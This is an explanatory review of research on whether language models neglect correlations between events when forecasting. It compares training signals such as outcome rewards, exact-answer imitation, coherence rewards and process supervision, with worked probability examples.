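No study appears to have measured how often a language model omits a shared cause when it writes a simulation for a forecast. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) has the closest direct measurement. It gave a language model descriptions of the variables in three well-known Bayesian networks, without the networks' names or links, and asked which variables influence which.

| Network | True links found | Proposed links that were right |
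|---|---|---|
| Asia (small textbook example) | 100% | 100% |
| Child | 80% | 54% |
| Sachs | 76% | 62% |

On the two larger networks, the model missed a fifth to a quarter of the links and proposed many that do not exist. Some of the misses are less serious because three of the proposed links in Sachs were only reversed, and a program with a reversed link still treats the two variables as related. A missing link can do more damage, but how much depends on the link's strength, which these percentages don't measure.

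People can supply the links between variables instead. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) took the links from 80 published Bayesian networks and used language models only to estimate the probabilities.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, gave nine language models neutral descriptions of data and asked each model for 45 statistical programs to model them. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. Of those that ran, 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 47% (GPT-4o mini) were statistically wrong, meaning that they predicted new data clearly worse than a correct program did. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right kind, caught none of the wrong programs.

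Xu and colleagues don't report how many of these programs lacked a link. The most common faults included the wrong type of distribution and "missing over-dispersion", which means that the real counts vary more than the program allows. Over-dispersion can be a sign of a shared cause. For example, a program might model the number of late shipments per day with a Poisson distribution, which treats the delays as independent. A strike delays many shipments at once, so the real numbers vary much more, and the program underestimates the chance of a day with very many late shipments.

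In a separate test, Xu and colleagues planted errors in correct programs, including missing links between successive observations. Comparing the programs' predictions with features of the real data, such as its spread, caught 56% of the errors. Another check, which generates artificial data from a program's own assumptions and tests whether the program can recover them, caught only 5%. A program can be consistent with its own assumptions even when they are wrong, just as a forecaster who multiplies related probabilities can be coherent.

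The checks also help models repair their programs. Of 98 faulty programs by seven of the stronger models, the models fixed 84% when told how the predictions failed to match the data, 71% after a review by another language model, and 46% with no specific feedback. When told that all software tests had passed, they fixed only 36%, apparently because this discouraged them from changing anything.

A company applying for two permits for one project has no such data of its own. It could count how often both offices approved comparable past projects, which here would be about 45 in 100 rather than 36. Without comparable projects, someone has to read the program and ask what could affect both decisions.

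## Training models to reason about dependence

A program can calculate probabilities correctly from the events and links a language model gives it, but the model still has to recognize when two events are related. Developers could try to train the model to do this. They would need a training signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and some signals can't detect correlation neglect.

In the strike and shipment example, the joint probability is 0.45, but a model that multiplies the marginal probabilities gets 0.30. The table shows how four training signals would treat that mistake.

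| Signal | Compares the model's answer with | Penalises 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | What happened | On average, over many questions |
| Imitation of an exact answer | The exact probability | Every time |
| Coherence reward | The model's other answers | Only if they imply a different number |
| Process supervision | A judgement of each step | Only if the grader notices the assumption |

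### Rewards from real outcomes

Suppose that training rewards low Brier scores. If the strike and the delay both happen, the answer 0.30 scores 0.49 and the answer 0.45 scores 0.3025, so the correct answer is better by 0.1875. If they don't both happen, 0.30 scores 0.09 and 0.45 scores 0.2025, so the mistake is better by 0.1125. The average advantage of the correct answer is

0.45 × 0.1875 − 0.55 × 0.1125 = 0.0225

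On 55% of questions like this one, the mistaken answer therefore earns the higher reward. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.15, nearly seven times the average, so it takes about 170 independent questions for the advantage to reach two standard errors. Even then, a real improvement would reach that threshold only about half the time. Detecting a smaller mistake, with a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.15, would take about 1,500 questions.

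The training signal doesn't have to be statistically significant, because small updates in the right direction add up over thousands of questions. But the questions have to be about joint events, and only a few can depend on the same election or strike. Developers could build them by pairing events whose results they already know, much as ForecastBench once paired open questions.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*ALPHABET*, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on the outcomes of real events. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model searched a dated news archive, read articles, ran Python code and gave a probability for each possible outcome. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market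 Polymarket. The model forecast each event on 3 to 10 dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks.

On 230 later events, training lowered the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Most of these questions have several options and the score sums the squared errors across them, so the figures aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.

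Most of the gain came from the model getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to the model before and after training, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Articles the trained version found improved a reader's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained version was also 0.035 better with no articles, so part of the gain didn't come from using evidence better. None of the results concerns the probability that two related events both happen.

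GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Ye and colleagues used, can push a model toward wrong probabilities because of how it normally scales rewards. It compares a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose that half the answers in a large group are 0.30 and half are 0.45, which is the correct probability that both events happen. The rewards differ by 0.1875 if both events happen and by 0.1125 if they don't, but dividing by the spread makes these differences equal. The correct answer then gains in 45% of cases and loses by the same amount in 55%, so training pushes the model toward the mistaken answer of 0.30. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive, the model's target in this example would be about 0.33.

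They therefore left out the division. In two training runs that differed only in this step and used a logarithmic score as the reward, the Brier score was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. The model's top-ranked option was correct about equally often in both runs.

The model's instructions include a paragraph on "probability algebra" that directs it to use Python for chains of conditional probabilities, the chance that at least one of several events happens, mixtures of scenarios and Bayesian updates. A mixture of scenarios is the right method for the government permits, and the instructions also recommend simulation when uncertain quantities interact. But they never require the model to check whether events are related, so it could follow them and still treat the five permits as independent. They also require the model to confirm decisive facts in more than one article, but not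 to check whether the articles share a source.

### Imitating an exact answer

If the exact probability is known, training can reward answers for being close to it. Sun and colleagues used the reward 1 − (stated probability − exact probability)². In the strike example, the answer 0.45 earns 1 and 0.30 earns 0.9775. The advantage is still 0.0225, but the reward does not depend on a random outcome, so a single question shows which answer is better.

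Exact probabilities exist only for artificial problems, so this method is useful for forecasting only if the skill transfers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested transfer with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user chooses. The user chooses according to hidden preferences about four features, such as price and duration. A program called the Bayesian Assistant does the same task by assigning a probability to each of the 624 possible sets of preferences and updating those probabilities with Bayes' rule. After five rounds, it picks the user's flight 81% of the time.

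Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the user's true choices and another on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Both copies were trained only on the flight task. The table shows percent accuracy after five rounds. Guessing would score 33% on flights and hotels.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
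| Gemma 2 9B | True choices | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Program's recommendations | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | True choices | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Program's recommendations | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | True choices | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Program's recommendations | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Models trained to imitate the program's imperfect guesses did better in every case than models trained on the correct answers. This is probably because the correct answer depends on preferences that nobody could know after one or two rounds, while the program recommends the best choice given the evidence so far. Forecasting has the same problem, since the outcome is 0 or 1 even when the best available forecast is 0.45. The result also held when 500 people replaced the simulated users, although accuracy fell for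 all methods because people's choices often didn't match their stated preferences.

The flight task involves one kind of dependence. If a user picks a flight that is both cheaper and shorter than the others, either feature could explain the choice. Evidence that the user cares about price then makes duration a less likely reason. The Bayesian program makes this adjustment, so a model has to approximate it to imitate the program well. But the trained models were never asked how likely a user was to have both preferences, so the study doesn't show whether they would stop multiplying the probabilities of related events.

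Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the trained Gemma models. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on true choices. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it had inferred about the user, and the estimates for the copy trained on the program's recommendations were closer to the program's beliefs. Transferring that copy's activity into the other copy improved the other copy's recommendations, but not to the same level. Training on the program's recommendations therefore seems to have improved both the model's inferences and how it used them.

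Qiu and colleagues had the resources to train only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit.

### Training on copied reports

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* comes closest to training models directly against double counting. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on yes-or-no questions with exact answers. Each prompt gave a prior, the sources' past records and a series of reports, and stated whether each report was a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one.

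The exact posterior counts every measurement once and also allows for a subtler dependence between different measurements from the same source. Suppose a source was right in 8 of 10 past checks. Its first measurement multiplies the odds by 3 rather than 4, because the record is short. A second new measurement from the same source multiplies them by only 2.5, because both measurements are weak evidence if the source is less reliable than its record suggests.

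One kind of training taught the models the exact probability for individual prompts. The other added three rules about how answers to different prompts must relate: repeating a report must not change the answer, a new measurement must shift the log-odds by the same amount whether or not repeats came before it, and the order of the reports must not matter. The table compares the two.

| Measure | Qwen, exact answers | Qwen, with rules | Phi, exact answers | Phi, with rules |
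|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds after eight repeats (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in the effect of a new measurement (log-odds) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Share of the correct difference between a new and a repeated report | 3% | 78% | 7% | 77% |

For a claim that starts at 50%, an increase of 1.01 in log-odds would raise the probability to 73% with no new evidence, while an increase of 0.09 would raise it to 52%.

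The comparison favors the rules because the prompts for the exact-answer training contained no repeats, so those models could not learn how to treat them. Training on exact answers to prompts with repeats might have closed part of the gap, but none of the four training versions the paper lists does this. The prompts that did contain repeats stated which reports were repeats, so the models did not learn to detect them.

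### Rewards for answers that fit together

Most real questions have no exact answer to imitate, but a model's answers to related questions can still contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar suggest, but have not tested, penalizing a model during training for the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book could make from its answers. A trainer would ask the model about a group of related events, find the best Dutch book with a linear program, and give the whole group a reward that falls as the profit rises. This needs no outcomes or grader, and they think it might also be less noisy than a reward from another model. Their main model was almost coherent when it answered all the questions in one request, so they hope that training could make a model consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

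A coherence reward alone could teach a model to give coherent but uninformed answers, such as a probability of 0.25 for each of the four ranges of a stock's return, regardless of how the stock has behaved. A model would also earn the reward if it multiplied the probabilities of related stocks as if the stocks were independent, as explained earlier.

Such a reward could even remove some of what the model has already learned. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a strike, 0.75 to a late shipment given a strike, and 0.30 to both together. Raising the joint probability to 0.45 makes these answers coherent, but so does lowering the conditional probability to 0.5. Both changes receive the same reward, although the second erases the only sign that the model had learned the events were related.

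Adding outcome supervision could prevent this. If training on outcomes keeps the model's probability of a strike near 0.6 and its probability of a late shipment given a strike near 0.75, the only coherent joint probability is about 0.45. The coherence reward would push the model toward that value even without training questions about both events together. There appear to be no published results on combining outcome supervision with a coherence reward for related events.

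### Rewards for individual steps

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as when two errors about the five permits cancel out, and a signal based only on the final answer can't detect the fault. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how checking only outcomes can encourage this kind of reasoning.

Process supervision trains a model with feedback on its reasoning steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared reward models (models that score another model's answers) trained on final answers with those trained on individual steps. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), those trained on final answers learned to approximate step-level feedback, but reliably correct reasoning still required actual feedback on steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by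 Step* and released PRM800K, a set of step-level labels for solutions to mathematics problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this work with showing that step-level supervision can improve reasoning.

Researchers now use "process reward model" to mean two things. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the model estimates whether each step is correct, and its training labels mark the first wrong step. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far.

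Human labels for steps are expensive, so developers often estimate the second kind of score automatically. They cut a solution off after a step, have a model complete it many times, and record how many completions reach the right answer. If a solution to the problem of two permits multiplies 0.6 by 0.6, nearly every completion from that step will end at 0.36. The exact answer is 0.45, so the step correctly gets a score near zero.

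This works only because someone knows the answer is 0.45. For a real forecast, the trainer knows only whether the company got both permits, so the score for each step is as noisy as outcome supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues more generally that learned checks can add detail to a training target without changing where the target comes from. Also, if most of the training problems are about coins and dice, multiplying usually gives the right answer, and a reward model could learn to reward it on every problem.

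### Which step a grader should mark

Here is a faulty solution to the problem of two permits, where each office approves with probability 0.9 if the government supports the project and 0.3 if not:

1. Office 1 approves with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.
2. Office 2 approves with probability 0.6, for the same reason.
3. The company needs both permits, so multiply the two probabilities.
4. 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
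5. The company has a 36% chance of getting both permits.

A grader should mark step 3 as wrong because it treats the two decisions as independent, although both depend on the government's position. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct. The mistake is easy to miss because the solution never states the assumption. *FoE* (2026), which traces wrong steps back to the steps that led to them, includes an example that is easier to grade because its solution begins "Assume the two draws are independent."

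Good instructions help a grader locate errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the earliest error in solutions to mathematics problems. Its instructions were to count an unjustified or false assumption as an error, but not a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result. Under these instructions, the earliest error here would be step 3. The grader also received a correct reference solution, which for the permits would show 0.45.

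Without a reference solution, a grader that also multiplies the two probabilities would probably approve every line, since the arithmetic is right. Training would then reward the mistake every time, whereas outcome supervision would at least penalise it whenever the company got both permits. This is a realistic worry because Kim and colleagues found that models overrate less accurate models, especially ones from the same developer.

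A grader that can solve a problem may still mark the wrong step as the error. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases in which a tutor based on GPT-4 solved a problem correctly but misidentified where the first error occurred in someone else's solution. If a grader marked step 4 as the error here, training would discourage correct multiplication.

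Asking the grader to explain its verdicts might help, since "multiply, because the events are independent" is easier to question than a bare approval. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one such grader, which writes a reason before each verdict. Another option is to give the grader a checklist. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gave a grading model a list of error types and a worked solution covering the prior, the likelihood, Bayes' rule and the final decision. A checklist for related events would also need to ask what justifies each multiplication. But a model could learn to write "these events may be related" and then multiply anyway, so the grader would also have to check that the number changed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

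### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of whether process supervision reduces correlation neglect or conjunction errors. Two papers with related titles address other problems. *P2S* (2026), short for "Probabilistic Process Supervision", presents a method for general question answering. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to the reward model's own uncertainty.

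The nearest test is by Sun and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to estimate a probability from evidence as an intermediate step, then choose an action with stated costs as its final answer. Rewarding only the action improved the model's actions but hardly improved its probabilities. This may be partly because many wrong probabilities lead to the right action. For example, estimates of 0.30 and 0.45 lead to the same best action unless the costs put the cut-off for acting between them.

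Sun and colleagues improved language models' probability estimates and actions by rewarding first the estimate and then an action that fits it. The gain in actions shrank when they asked for the action in a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier estimate. One of the three tasks took its exact answers from a weather model with 56 related variables, but the study didn't measure how well the language models handled the relations between them.

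A direct test could use short stories that a program generates from small Bayesian networks, as BLInD does, so that every answer is exact. In half of them the events would be related, and in the other half independent, with similar wording. Otherwise, a model could succeed by always raising its joint probabilities. Copies of one model would then train on the same stories with different signals:

- one simulated outcome per story, scored with the Brier score;
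- the exact probability;
- the Dutch-book profit over a group of questions about the story;
- step labels from the program that generated the story;
- step labels from a language model that sees no reference solution.

The program could produce its step labels by planting errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds matched pairs of correct and faulty reasoning with known types of error, including a missing prerequisite. For this program, the faulty version would multiply the events' probabilities without checking whether the events are independent.

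The test stories should cover new subjects and leave the link between the events unstated, as it would be in the news. For the two permits, an answer could be scored by how far it moves from the product, 0.36, toward the correct 0.45, with 0.36 scoring 0 and 0.45 scoring 1. Stories about independent events would show whether the model overcorrects, and new versions of the Linda problem would show whether any gain extends to conjunction errors. Checking the same improvement on real forecasts would take about 470 independent pairs of events.

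Comparing the two sets of step labels would separate problems with the training method from problems with the grader. If the program's labels reduced correlation neglect and the language model's labels did not, the obstacle would be errors that the language model misses when grading. If neither helped on new subjects, the models would probably have learned to handle the training stories without learning to look for a shared cause.
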